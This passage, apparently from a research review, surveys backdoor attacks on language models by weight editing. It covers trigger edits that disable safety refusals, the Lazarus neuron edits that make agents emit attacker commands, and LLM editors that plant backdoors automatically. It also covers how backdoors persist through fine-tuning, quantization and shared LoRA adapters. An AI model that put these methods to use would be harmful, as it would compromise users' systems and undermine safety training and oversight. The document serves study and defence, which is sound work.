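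On Llama-3-8B, using ROME to plant a single gender stereotype also raised the rate of biased answers to questions about race, from 29.6% to 51.1%, averaged over five such edits. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the attack is hard to notice. The main paper reports those scores only for Llama-3-8B, so they don't show whether an edit would be as hard to notice in a model that is harder to edit.

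### Edits that defeat safety training

Several recent methods edit a model so that it complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present and otherwise refuses them as before. *SAFETYEDIT* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, SafetyEdit, with the earlier JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit on two Llama and two Qwen3 models. It does not re-run JEST, another published edit with the same aim.

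The table gives results for 191 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, labelled unsafe, with the trigger (before the slash) and without it (after the slash).

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0 / 2.6 | 7.9 / 15.2 | 10.5 / 12.6 | 11.5 / 13.1 |
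| JailbreakEdit | 47.6 / 3.7 | 45.5 / 19.4 | 14.1 / 2.1 | 59.7 / 16.2 |
| DualEdit | 63.9 / 4.2 | 78.0 / 16.8 | 34.0 / 11.5 | 65.4 / 16.8 |
| SteerEdit | 70.2 / 28.8 | 78.0 / 28.3 | no selective edit | no selective edit |
| SafetyEdit | 80.1 / 4.2 | 93.2 / 18.8 | 92.7 / 11.5 | 92.7 / 15.7 |

SafetyEdit raises the triggered rate by 79 to 85 points over the unedited model's on every model. DualEdit raises it by 54 to 70 points on three of them but only 24 on Qwen3-4B. JailbreakEdit raises it by 48 points on Qwen3-8B and less than 4 on Qwen3-4B. With 191 requests, chance can move a rate near 50% by about seven points either way, far too little to explain these gaps.

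The Qwen family as a whole doesn't seem to resist edits designed around the feed-forward layers. JailbreakEdit and DualEdit both belong to the line of such methods that began with ROME. On Qwen3-8B, JailbreakEdit had slightly more effect than on either Llama model, and DualEdit had only somewhat less. The edits worked less well on the smaller Qwen3-4B, so researchers who tested only one Qwen model could have reached either conclusion about the family.

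The untriggered rates need the same subtraction, because the unedited models also gave some unsafe answers. With SafetyEdit, Llama-3.1-8B answered 18.8% of untriggered requests unsafely, compared with 15.2% of the same requests before the edit. SteerEdit raised the rate on Llama-3-8B from 2.6% to 28.8%, so that edit weakens the model's refusals even when nobody uses the trigger.

JailbreakEdit also damaged some models but not others. It lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 15.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5 for Qwen3-4B, but by at most 0.2 for the other two models. SafetyEdit lowered no model's score by more than 0.3 points. DualEdit normally did little harm to MMLU scores, but when Ke and colleagues refitted it with their own trigger convention, the score fell by 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model outside the main comparison.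 An editing method can therefore work as an attack on a new model but damage it too much for the attack to stay hidden.

SafetyEdit's effect looks less uniform across models when Qwen3-1.7B is included. On that model, it raised unsafe answers on HarmBench from 32.5% to 77.5%, a gain of 45 points. Ke and colleagues left the model out of the main comparison because its safety training is weak, so the edit had less to overcome.

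The choice of test requests can reverse which model appears more exposed to an attack. On HarmBench, DualEdit's success rate was 63.9% on Llama-3-8B and 34.0% on Qwen3-4B. On 288 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, scored by the same classifier, it was 18.1% on Llama-3-8B and 40.6% on Qwen3-4B. SafetyEdit's lead over DualEdit also depends on the requests, since DualEdit beat it on Qwen3-8B in two of the five other collections.

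### SteerEdit on Qwen3

SteerEdit is the clearest failure in the comparison. Ke and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, and their version worked on both Llama models but did not produce an edit that responded selectively to the trigger on either Qwen3 model. They say they could not establish that their Qwen3 version was faithful to the original, and they leave it out of the ranking. The result therefore shows that one reconstruction failed, and the method might do better if its authors implemented it.

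SteerEdit's failure on Qwen3 came from the difficulty of turning a push towards compliance into a weight change that acts only when the trigger is present. The push itself worked on Qwen3 when applied directly, by altering the model's internal vectors as it ran. It raised the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request, from 2.6 to 36.2 out of 100 on Qwen3-8B and from 3.0 to 31.9 on Qwen3-4B.

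The weight edit had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. At five strengths, the scores with and without the trigger all stayed between 1.5 and 2.6. On HarmBench, the strongest version produced unsafe answers to 18.3% of triggered requests and 16.2% of untriggered ones. When Ke and colleagues relaxed the constraint that SteerEdit uses to protect ordinary behaviour, Qwen3-8B scored 10 with the trigger and 6 without it, which is still a weak effect. Qwen3-4B scored 26 with the trigger and 29 without it, so the edit changed its behaviour but the trigger did not control it.

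Ke and colleagues offer an explanation based on SteerEdit's constraint, which confines its weight change to directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. In the layer they examined, a single direction carried 49.7% of the energy (the sum of the squared values) of ordinary keys in Qwen3-8B and 40.7% in Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that such concentration leaves little room for a change that depends on the trigger.

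The measurement does not quite establish this explanation. Concentration along one direction would by itself seem to leave many other directions nearly unused, with room for an edit. The explanation works better if the trigger's keys also lie mainly along the directions that ordinary keys occupy, because protecting ordinary behaviour would then suppress the trigger's signal too, which would be the separability problem again. The energy figures come from three models and don't show where the trigger's keys lie, and Ke and colleagues offer their account only as a hypothesis.

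SteerEdit's selectivity on Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the test data. Ke and colleagues chose the edit's strength using 288 StrongREJECT requests, and on those requests it raised unsafe answers without the trigger by only 2.4 points over the unedited model. On HarmBench, the same configuration raised them by 13.1 points. Ke and colleagues note that this does not contradict the SteerEdit paper's claim to preserve ordinary behaviour, which is based on different data.

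### How the judge changes the score

Success on BadEdit's classification tasks is easy to score because each has one correct target label. Compliance with a harmful request is much harder to score because an edited model may begin in a cooperative tone and then refuse, or write fluently about something else. Ke and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying five criteria to the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 100 JailbreakBench requests. The edited models received the trigger and the unedited model did not.

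| Criterion | Unedited | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit | SteerEdit | SafetyEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears to comply (%) | 2 | 94 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| Llama Guard labels it unsafe (%) | 5 | 50 | 72 | 73 | 89 |
| StrongREJECT score (0–100) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 47.9 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| Share of the request's requirements met (0–100) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Completes the harmful task (%) | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 69 |

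JailbreakEdit ranks first on apparent compliance but last on task completion, where it scores below the unedited model. SteerEdit ranks last among the edits on apparent compliance and second on task completion. Even SafetyEdit's answers met, on average, less than a third of what the requests asked for, although the classifier labelled 89% of them unsafe.

The success criterion affects conclusions about portability as much as it affects the ranking of methods. On HarmBench, JailbreakEdit's rate of apparent compliance is 94% on Llama-3.1-8B and 88% on Qwen3-8B, but only 32% on Llama-3-8B and 25% on Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the method carries over to some models and not to others. On the stricter StrongREJECT scale, its answers score between 2 and 18 on all four models, and on two of them the score is lower than before the edit, so by this measure the method had little success on any of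 the four.

Stricter criteria also have problems. A DeepSeek model scored the last three rows of the table, so any systematic error it makes could affect all three. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between its scores cannot replace human checking. They first tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but it refused to assess some of the harmful answers, and leaving those out could have favoured one method over another.

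### Tuning, model choice and missing failures

When a study reports that its method works on several models, that result includes any tuning done for each model. Li and colleagues changed which layers they edited from model to model and kept the rest of BadEdit the same. Ke and colleagues went further and searched over places and strengths for the edit on each model, testing every candidate on validation requests. The resulting edits differ in size, and one component was needed on three models but not on the other two. They list this model-specific search among their method's limitations. Their reported fitting time of about 42 seconds excludes the search and was measured on Llama-3-8B with a different configuration from the one in the main comparison.

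Earlier methods also needed tuning for each model. DualEdit's published choice of layer did not work on Qwen3 or Llama-3, so Ke and colleagues had to choose a new one for each model. An attacker who ran the published code unchanged on a new model could easily fail, even if the attack would have worked after tuning. Success after tuning shows that a working edit exists for that model, but it gives little idea of how much effort an attacker would need to find one.

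SafetyEdit ranked first in a comparison for which its own team tuned and ran the competing methods. The paper describes this process in considerable detail, but that doesn't guarantee equal effort on every method. Each method also kept its own trigger conventions, which can greatly affect success rates. Moving the trigger to a different position in the prompt raised SafetyEdit's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 52% to 89%.

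The four studies cover a narrow range of models. All include a Llama model, and no edited model has more than 13 billion parameters. None uses a mixture of experts, so the studies don't test the routing problem. Ke and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning and limited answers to 192 tokens, so their results don't show whether an edit would survive long reasoning.

Published comparisons probably make editing methods look more portable than they are, because researchers have little reason to add a model on which their method failed. BadEdit's appendix contains results for three extra models, with no failures. MEGen's second model appears in only two of the five tasks. Chen and colleagues had less at stake in any one method and published a full grid of results, many of them weak. A rival team found the two most informative failures, DualEdit's choice of layer and SteerEdit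 on Qwen3, when it tried to use those methods as baselines.

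## Experiments with neuron edits, memory tables and automated editors

The editing methods described so far needed a researcher to decide where and how strongly to edit each new model. In late 2026, several groups tried to remove the need for that expertise. A team at Microsoft edited only a few neurons, which the same automatic procedure selects in every model. Others had a general-purpose language model do the whole job. All of these attacks are refitted to each model, so they don't show whether an edit copied from one model works in another. They do show how much of the search for an edit a program can repeat on a new model without a specialist's help.

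### Lazarus: one neuron for each token

Zeng and colleagues designed Lazarus to attack agents by making the model output a short command, which the victim's agent software would run. Lazarus finds dormant neurons, which the model hardly uses on ordinary text, and rewrites each one to promote a single token of the command when the trigger is present. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons in a layer that may have more than 12,000.

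A set of neurons counts as dormant if switching them all off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In two of the three models, the team could switch off 128 well-chosen neurons and change the predictions by an average KL divergence of less than 0.001. The supply of dormant neurons therefore doesn't limit the attack on those models.

The targets were NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The table gives results for Nemotron and Qwen when the trigger appears while the agent is working, for instance in a tool's output.

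| Model | Neurons edited | Fitting examples | Success rate (%) | KL divergence without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0.0024 |

None of the four edits produced a false activation in these tests. On Nemotron, success was already close to its maximum with 23 examples, and edits made with a larger set disturbed ordinary predictions only about an eighth as much. On Qwen, the disturbance was small from the start, and the larger set raised success by 33 points.

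The attack needs more data than the figure of 23 examples suggests. Zeng's team first chose the neurons using the full set of trigger-free training examples, then compared 18 configurations on a separate validation set at each reduced sample size. An attacker with only 23 examples in total would have neither the full training set nor the validation set.

For Gemma, the edits succeeded on 98.7% of validation examples with a trigger in the user's request and on 100% of those with a trigger the model encountered while working. Validation scores tend to overstate performance because Zeng and colleagues used the same examples to choose the settings. Qwen scored 98.2% on its validation examples and 83.7% on the test set. They suggest that improving results on Qwen and Gemma in longer sessions may take more data or further optimisation.

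The paper's abstract describes Qwen and Gemma as "equally vulnerable". The evidence supports this in the sense that editing a few neurons can plant a command in any of the three models, but the success rates differ. With 23 examples, the attack worked about half as often on Qwen as on Nemotron.

The gap doesn't show that Qwen is more robust, though, because the Qwen test was harder. The Nemotron sessions all used a single agent program, whereas the Qwen test set included a program absent from the fitting data. The triggers also differed, because the team picked a string for each model that already appeared in about half of that model's agent sessions. These differences could explain some of the 16-point gap at full sample size.

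Ordinary training also accounts for much of the reported scores. Lazarus first calculates new weights for the chosen neurons, then refines them by gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, with all other weights frozen. When the team skipped the calculation and trained the same neurons from their original values, success on new tasks was still 78% to 88% on Qwen and 97% to 98% on Nemotron. The version that produced the main results therefore resembles a very small fine-tuning run more than ROME or MEMIT.

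### Recorded sessions and free generation

Most of these scores come from recorded sessions. Zeng's team took a session that the unedited model had produced, placed the command after the trigger, and checked whether the edited model's most probable token matched the command at each position. They always supplied the correct earlier tokens, so one wrong prediction could not cause later ones.

A model that fully matches on this test would write the whole command from that point if it always chose its most probable token. But agents often choose less probable tokens at random, and they may reason at length before acting. They also generate some of their own context, so the text before the trigger may differ from the recording.

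Only Nemotron was tested in free generation, where it wrote up to two responses per session and received real feedback from its tools. It produced the command in 98.9% of sessions when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when it met the trigger during the work. With the second kind of trigger, the false activation rate rose from zero to 0.14%, or about three sessions in 2,169. Recorded scores were thus a good guide to Nemotron's behaviour. Qwen's recorded scores were lower, so its results on the two tests could differ more.

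A single edit works less well when it must cover several agent programs. Each program expects commands in its own notation, and a command in the wrong notation may not run. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single edit of 60 neurons to Qwen, using examples in 15 notations. It succeeded in 75% of cases with one program whose notation was in the examples and 26% with another, compared with the 40% reported earlier for a program whose notation was not included. In 88 of the 96 failures with the program where the edit did worst, the model predicted every token of the command correctly but made a mistake in the notation around it.

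The edits did little visible damage to Qwen's ordinary performance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the agent carries out, the original model completed 41 of 88 tasks and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, chance could explain a difference of four. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one edited version and to 60.4% in the other. Tests of this size would not expose the tampering, although inspecting the weights often does.

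### What the theorem requires

Zeng and colleagues also prove that a command of P tokens needs at most P edited neurons if two conditions hold. The internal vectors at the P positions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, and the model must be able to rank each token of the command first for some internal vector.

Keeping ordinary behaviour intact also requires separability. For each position in the command, there must be a flat boundary through the origin of the model's internal space that clearly separates that position's vector from the vectors for every other position in the command and every ordinary input under consideration. A neuron can then respond at its own position and stay almost inactive everywhere else.

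If separability holds, the average difference between the original and edited models' predictions on those ordinary inputs is at most

√(κ/2) + ε

where κ is the KL divergence caused by switching off the chosen neurons, and ε can be as small as the attacker likes. The difference here is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. With κ at 0.001, the first term is about 0.022. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the attacker's sample and says nothing about other text that the model may meet.

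To test whether separability is plausible, Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell triggered contexts from ordinary ones by their internal vectors. Accuracy exceeded 96% on all three models. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the theorem allows no errors on the covered inputs and needs a separate boundary for each token of the command, a gap the team acknowledges. They also found that a classifier could do better than chance on text that ended before the trigger appeared, so some of the accuracy probably came from recognising the kind of task rather than the trigger.

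The proof doesn't fully cover Gemma because it assumes that a feed-forward layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, whereas Gemma rescales the output first. The team kept the rescaling when they fitted the edits to Gemma, so the experiment tests the real model.

Conditions of this kind could hold in models from many families, so there is reason to expect the procedure to carry over. They aren't enough to predict how well it will work on a particular model. As with least-squares editing, that depends on how clearly the model represents the trigger where the edit acts.

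### Components that only some models have

Lazarus edits gated feed-forward layers, which most current language models contain. All three models it targets are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights. The results therefore don't show whether the method would work on a mixture-of-experts model, which routes different tokens through different weights.

*BadEngram* has a narrower range because it refits a memory table, a component that only some architectures have. Even a perfect success rate on models with such tables would not show how vulnerable other models are. To plant the same behaviour in a model without a memory table, an attacker would need a different method.

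### Editors that can test their changes

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the idea behind Lazarus in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. They call the discovery autonomous in the abstract but describe it as "a targeted use" of the agent in the main text. They spent the following months turning the idea into a tested method.

Other researchers have since asked language models to carry out whole edits. In weight-space programming, someone gives a general-purpose language model another network's weights and a plain-language description of the desired behaviour, and the language model decides what to change. In an early, benign demonstration, Takehi and colleagues used a language model to fix reasoning loops in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing 0.016% of its weights.

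Liu, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) applied the idea to backdoors in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They used a single inexpensive editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at low reasoning effort to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Each edited model had to call positive reviews negative when the trigger was present and otherwise classify reviews as it had before the edit, including in four cases where the prompt contained something similar to the trigger.

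The editor had about 770 labelled reviews and could run the target model on a GPU within a fixed budget. It received no formula, gradients or advice on where to edit. For each model, the team ran three sessions with IMDb film reviews and three with Yelp business reviews, 18 in all.

Every session ended with a working edit. The mean success rate was 99.2% on the review collection used for editing and 97.6% on the other collection. The unedited models made the same mistake in 0.7% to 5.1% of cases. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average.

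Some runs were much weaker than the averages. SmolLM3 edits fitted to Yelp reviews averaged 91.4% on IMDb, but the standard deviation of 13.7 points over three sessions implies that one session reached only about 75%. Edits fitted to Yelp were also less selective on IMDb, where the worst error rate on inputs resembling the trigger rose by about 9 to 11 points on average. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points on average, but one edited Qwen model lost 6.25 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

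In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on the same relative position in the network, although the three models have different numbers of layers. In the other session, which produced the damaged Qwen model, it edited a different position and needed a larger change. One session on Llama changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model, while most sessions changed nearly all of a much larger table. As in the studies of factual editing, different changes to one model could produce the same behaviour.

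Liu and colleagues tested only English sentiment classification with one fixed prompt layout. The two possible answers were single words available to the editor in advance, and choosing between them is much easier than producing a command of several tokens in the right notation. The largest target model had 3 billion parameters.

### Editors that must work blind

Wang and colleagues, at Shandong University, gave their editors much less help. An editor could read the target's weights, but it had no examples of the task and could not run the target or compute gradients. The researchers tested each edited model afterwards and did not give the editor the results.

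The experiment compared five editors on three targets: a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an image classifier called ResNet-18, and the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which sorted news articles into four categories. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on unmodified inputs, both in per cent.

| Editor | Digits | Images | News articles |
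|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.58 / 94.99 | 1.29 / 91.96 | 0.94 / 94.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 90.53 | 100 / 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 83.54 | 0.88 / 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 85.83 | 0.94 / 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 69.47 | 3.45 / 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 / 94.99 | 1.29 / 91.60 | 0.99 / 94.75 |

All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier, but this is weak evidence about language models. The trigger was a small patch at a fixed place in the image, and the classifier is so simple that its first weight matrix connects directly to the pixels, so an editor can probably work out which weights matter from the instruction alone. Astra changed only 6 weights, while the other editors changed between 913 and 8,475.

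Four editors succeeded on the image classifier, some with serious side effects. After DeepSeek's edit, the classifier assigned 24.4% of ordinary pictures from other classes to the attacker's class, up from 1.1%. The trigger still had a large effect, but a user would soon notice that something was wrong.

On the language model, only Astra's edit planted the backdoor. The edits by Sol and Hy4 had little effect of any kind and left the model almost as accurate as before, although Hy4 had changed 11 million weights. The edits by Kimi and DeepSeek lowered its accuracy by 14 and 19 points. Astra also reached 100% on two other versions of the same Qwen model, the original release and one fine-tuned by a different technique.

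Each cell in the table describes one edited model that Wang's team had available. Complete records of the editing attempts don't exist, so nobody knows how many tries each editor needed or how often it would succeed again. The table shows that Astra could do the task at least once, but it doesn't rule out that the other four could too.

Both university studies used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It failed on a language model of 0.5 billion parameters when it had no examples or test runs, but succeeded in all 18 sessions on models up to six times as large when it had both. That access is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the tasks, triggers and targets also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

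The session records from Tsinghua support the same conclusion. The editor's first attempts had success rates of 67% to 90%, but they raised errors on inputs resembling the trigger by as much as 25 to 55 points. The editor brought this increase below 4 points over several revisions, with an average of 3.8 candidate edits per session. Without feedback, it would presumably have stopped at something close to its first attempt.

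### Vision-language models

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended automated editing to models that take both images and text. The editors were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Three of the five target models were content moderators, which judge whether an image breaks a written policy, and the planted behaviour was to call the image safe. The other two answered questions about documents, and the planted behaviour was meant to be a fixed wrong answer.

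Success rates ranged from 93% to 100% on three moderation benchmarks and from 78% to 100% on three document benchmarks. The success measure excluded images that the edited model already called safe without the trigger, because counting them would have inflated the rates. Performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weak test on one of the moderation benchmarks, where the unedited models scored only about 0.5, so their scores had little room to fall.

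The lowest figure, 78%, came from Qwen2-VL-2B on a collection of scanned receipts. The trigger always produced the attacker's exact answer on receipts less than one and a half times as tall as they were wide, but did so only 55% of the time on receipts two to three times as tall as they were wide. When it failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer, never the correct one.

Unlike those in the other studies, these editors could design the trigger together with the weight edit. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to see, and they could choose a pattern that the particular model could easily detect. This probably makes it easier to succeed on a range of models. Working with a fixed trigger, such as a phrase that the victim will use anyway, is harder.

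The two editors solved the same problem in different ways. In the moderator ShieldGemma 2, Opus changed how the model reached its verdict, while Mythos changed the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model processed a triggered picture as if it were a blank grey one.

Each completed run cost less than $30. One of the eight runs failed because Anthropic's safety filter stopped Mythos before it made any test runs on its target. Whether an attack that relies on a commercial editor works therefore depends on the editor's provider as well as on the target.

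### Understanding, search or prior knowledge

Researchers disagree about how the editors succeed. Dabholkar and colleagues say theirs has a "native understanding" of the target's weights. Liu's team argue that their editor found the right place by investigating rather than just recalling it. On the sceptical side, Yao asks in the title of the paper cited earlier whether weight-space programming needs a language model.

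The argument that the editors understood the models rests mainly on the early part of each run. The editors in the vision study proposed their first edits after only a few test runs. On ShieldGemma 2, they recognised that the model was a simple classifier and planned the edit from its structure before taking any measurements. Their instructions also prohibited gradient descent and automated search.

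The rest of the run looks more like trial and error. Completed moderation runs used between 2,202 and 3,617 test calls, and the editors spent 64% to 90% of their calls on checking and correcting edits. The researchers also gave them considerable guidance, including editing tools, sample images, a scoring server and a written procedure for forming a hypothesis, making a change, measuring the result and repeating. The subtitle of *TrojanMaxxing* describes this as "one-shotting" backdoors, which is true only in the sense that a person gives the instruction once.

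The editor's prior knowledge is harder to measure. In all 18 Tsinghua sessions, the editor solved a system of linear equations built from the target's internal vectors, a calculation closely related to those used in ROME and MEMIT. Those methods have been public since 2022, and BadEdit since 2024, so a recent language model's training data very likely included descriptions of them. Cutting off the editor's internet access, as the vision study did, still leaves it able to use methods it learned in training.

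The editor failed at 171 of the 436 algebra operations it attempted, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence against recall. But someone who knows a method in outline also makes mistakes when applying it to an unfamiliar system, so the errors are consistent with both explanations. The team concede that the editor may have seen the target models' designs during its own training.

Astra's blind edit of Qwen2.5 is the hardest result to attribute to search, because the rules excluded test runs. It can't be pure recall either, because the right changes depend on the numbers in the weight file. However, the argument against search holds only if the editor kept to the rules. In early trials at Tsinghua, an editor with unrestricted programming tools multiplied stored internal vectors by the target's weights, which let it preview an edit's effect without using its budget of test runs. Liu's team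 then rebuilt the tools to make this impossible. Wang's team state that their editors could not run the target, but describe no comparable safeguard.

A fair test would give an ordinary program the same examples and the same number of test runs, let it try a standard editing formula at many places in the network, and compare its success with the language model's. Liu's team chose not to run human-designed methods in their setting, arguing that a person must supply the layer and the formula for those methods, while their editor had to find both itself. That is a reasonable objection to using the methods unchanged, but a program can search over layers too, as SafetyEdit showed.

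Yao's bound on linear edits also applies when the editor is a language model. If an edit changes a single linear table, the editor can improve on the least-squares formula only by choosing a better place to edit, better examples or a better target.

An attacker who holds the weights can test edits as often as necessary, so it hardly matters to them which explanation is right. The explanation matters more for predicting which models are at risk. If the editors succeed mainly by testing, automated editing should work on any model that the attacker can afford to run thousands of times, and cost will protect the largest models for a while. No target of an automated editor in these studies had more than about 4.3 billion parameters. If the editors rely on prior knowledge instead, they should have the most trouble with new or poorly documented architectures. All of the targets so far have been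 public models with well-known designs.

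## Copied edits, adapters and modified descendants

An attacker who can refit an edit to each model for a few dollars has little reason to copy it between models. But other people copy the edit whenever they fine-tune, compress or merge a model an attacker has altered. Whether the planted behaviour survives depends on what they do to the model and how closely the result is related to the original.

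### Fine-tuned descendants

Li and colleagues tested whether BadEdit's backdoors outlast further training. For the film-review and news tasks, they retrained the whole edited model on the task's complete clean training set. The other two tasks have no suitable training set, so they used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after this training. It includes logit anchoring, which usually held up best of the three fine-tuning attacks they compared with BadEdit.

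| Model | Task | Further training | BadEdit | Logit anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Film reviews | Same task | 100.0 → 100.0 | 54.7 → 29.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | News topics | Same task | 99.95 → 99.91 | 84.8 → 34.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Mother tongue | Instructions | 99.8 → 99.9 | 91.6 → 50.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Opinions | Instructions | 96.4 → 82.5 | 88.5 → 19.3 |
| GPT-J | Film reviews | Same task | 100.0 → 89.3 | 90.1 → 43.7 |
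| GPT-J | News topics | Same task | 100.0 → 85.1 | 86.9 → 18.0 |
| GPT-J | Mother tongue | Instructions | 99.97 → 99.85 | 88.5 → 37.6 |
| GPT-J | Opinions | Instructions | 96.9 → 84.4 | 96.2 → 13.7 |

Unedited models given the same training gave the attacker's answer on at most 0.13% of triggered inputs in the first three tasks and on 4% to 8% in the opinion task. Almost all of BadEdit's remaining success therefore comes from the edit.

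Retraining on the same task is a demanding test in one way, because it trains the model to give correct labels on the task that the backdoor targets. But the training data never contain the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the planted answer. The backdoor also survived better in GPT-2 XL, which lost almost nothing on the two classification tasks, than in GPT-J, which lost 11 and 15 points.

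The comparison with logit anchoring favours BadEdit because both attacks had only 15 examples. The results don't show whether a fine-tuned backdoor would fade as quickly if the attacker had trained it on plenty of data.

The mathematics of fine-tuning suggests one reason why a backdoor might survive. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, write the total change that plain gradient descent makes to a table of weights as a sum over training steps. With vectors as columns, it is

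Δ = −(η₁ g₁ x₁ᵀ + η₂ g₂ x₂ᵀ + …)

Here x₁ is the vector that enters the table at the first step, g₁ is the gradient of the training error with respect to the table's output, and η₁ is the step size. For a trigger with key k, fine-tuning changes the table's output by Δk, and each term of Δk contains a product xᵀk. These products are small when ordinary text seldom produces keys that resemble the trigger's, so the planted association barely changes. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly so that clean training would not remove the backdoor.

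This argument covers only one table. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which can move the trigger's key, and later layers, which can change the effect of the table's output. The trigger's rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the competing attacks used the same trigger and still lost most of their effect.

### Compressed descendants

Many users save memory by running a quantized copy of a model, which is compressed by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Li and colleagues tested BadEdit against further training and reworded prompts, but not against compression.

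Arithmetic suggests that rounding won't reliably remove an edit. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and an edit raises many weights by 0.02. About four in five of these weights still round to the same value as before. The other fifth are close enough to a boundary to move up by a full 0.1, so the average increase is still 0.02.

If the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, rounding adds noise to an edit but doesn't shrink it on average. The noise should matter less when the edit changes thousands of weights than when it makes small changes to a handful, because errors across many weights tend to cancel out. This is only a reason to expect edits to survive rounding, and the actual survival rate could differ a good deal between models and rounding methods.

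Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. In principle, it should work better against Lazarus than against BadEdit, because a program that prunes the least active neurons would remove Lazarus's dormant neurons first. BadEdit changes a whole table, so there is no small group of neurons to remove.

### Backdoors that wait for the user

Adapting a model can also activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers that stays dormant until the user adapts the model by prompt learning. Prompt learning trains a small addition to the model's input without changing the weights.

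In one test before adaptation, the trigger made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After prompt learning, it did so close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. Measuring the attack success rate on the downloaded model would therefore not have revealed the attack.

The researchers also ran six published defences on the poisoned models. Two classified all six models as clean, and a third flagged the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. Another suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on.

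The attacker has to anticipate how the victim will adapt the model and needs data that resemble the victim's. In one case where the data were a poor substitute, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its intended task. The attack also requires the victim to follow the attacker's recommendation on how to match the model's old classes to the new ones.

BadBone covers only image models and one kind of adaptation, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model would activate a backdoor. Quantization could also activate one, at least in principle. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized model, so a model can behave well while its quantized copy does not. An attacker might find quantization easier to plan for than fine-tuning, because standard software quantizes a given file in much the same way for everyone, while the result of fine-tuning depends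 on data the attacker may never see.

### Adapters as copied edits

People already exchange copied edits every day in the form of adapters. The usual kind comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of fine-tuning. Instead of retraining a table of weights W, the user freezes it and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin tables, B and A, are 8 numbers wide, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The user can share them as a small file, and anyone with the same base model can add them to their copy.

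In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024, later retitled *LoRATK*), Liu, Liu and colleagues at Rice University and Samsung studied what happens when an adapter file contains a backdoor. They used Llama-2-7B as the base model and reported that an adapter for it takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. They planted backdoors in two adapters, one for programming and one for mathematics, by adding poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of the normal training data.

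One backdoor made the model mention one company when a user asked about another. The share of such answers rose from zero to 85% with the programming adapter and 92.5% with the mathematics adapter. A second backdoor made answers about a politician negative. Their average positivity score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 73 to 30 with one adapter and from 76 to 32 with the other. A topic triggers each backdoor, so an ordinary user can activate it by accident.

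The poisoned adapters remained useful. On a programming test, the base model scored 0.174 alone, 0.198 with the clean adapter, and 0.194 and 0.220 with the two poisoned ones. The mathematics adapters showed a similar pattern. A user who compared scores before installing an adapter would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

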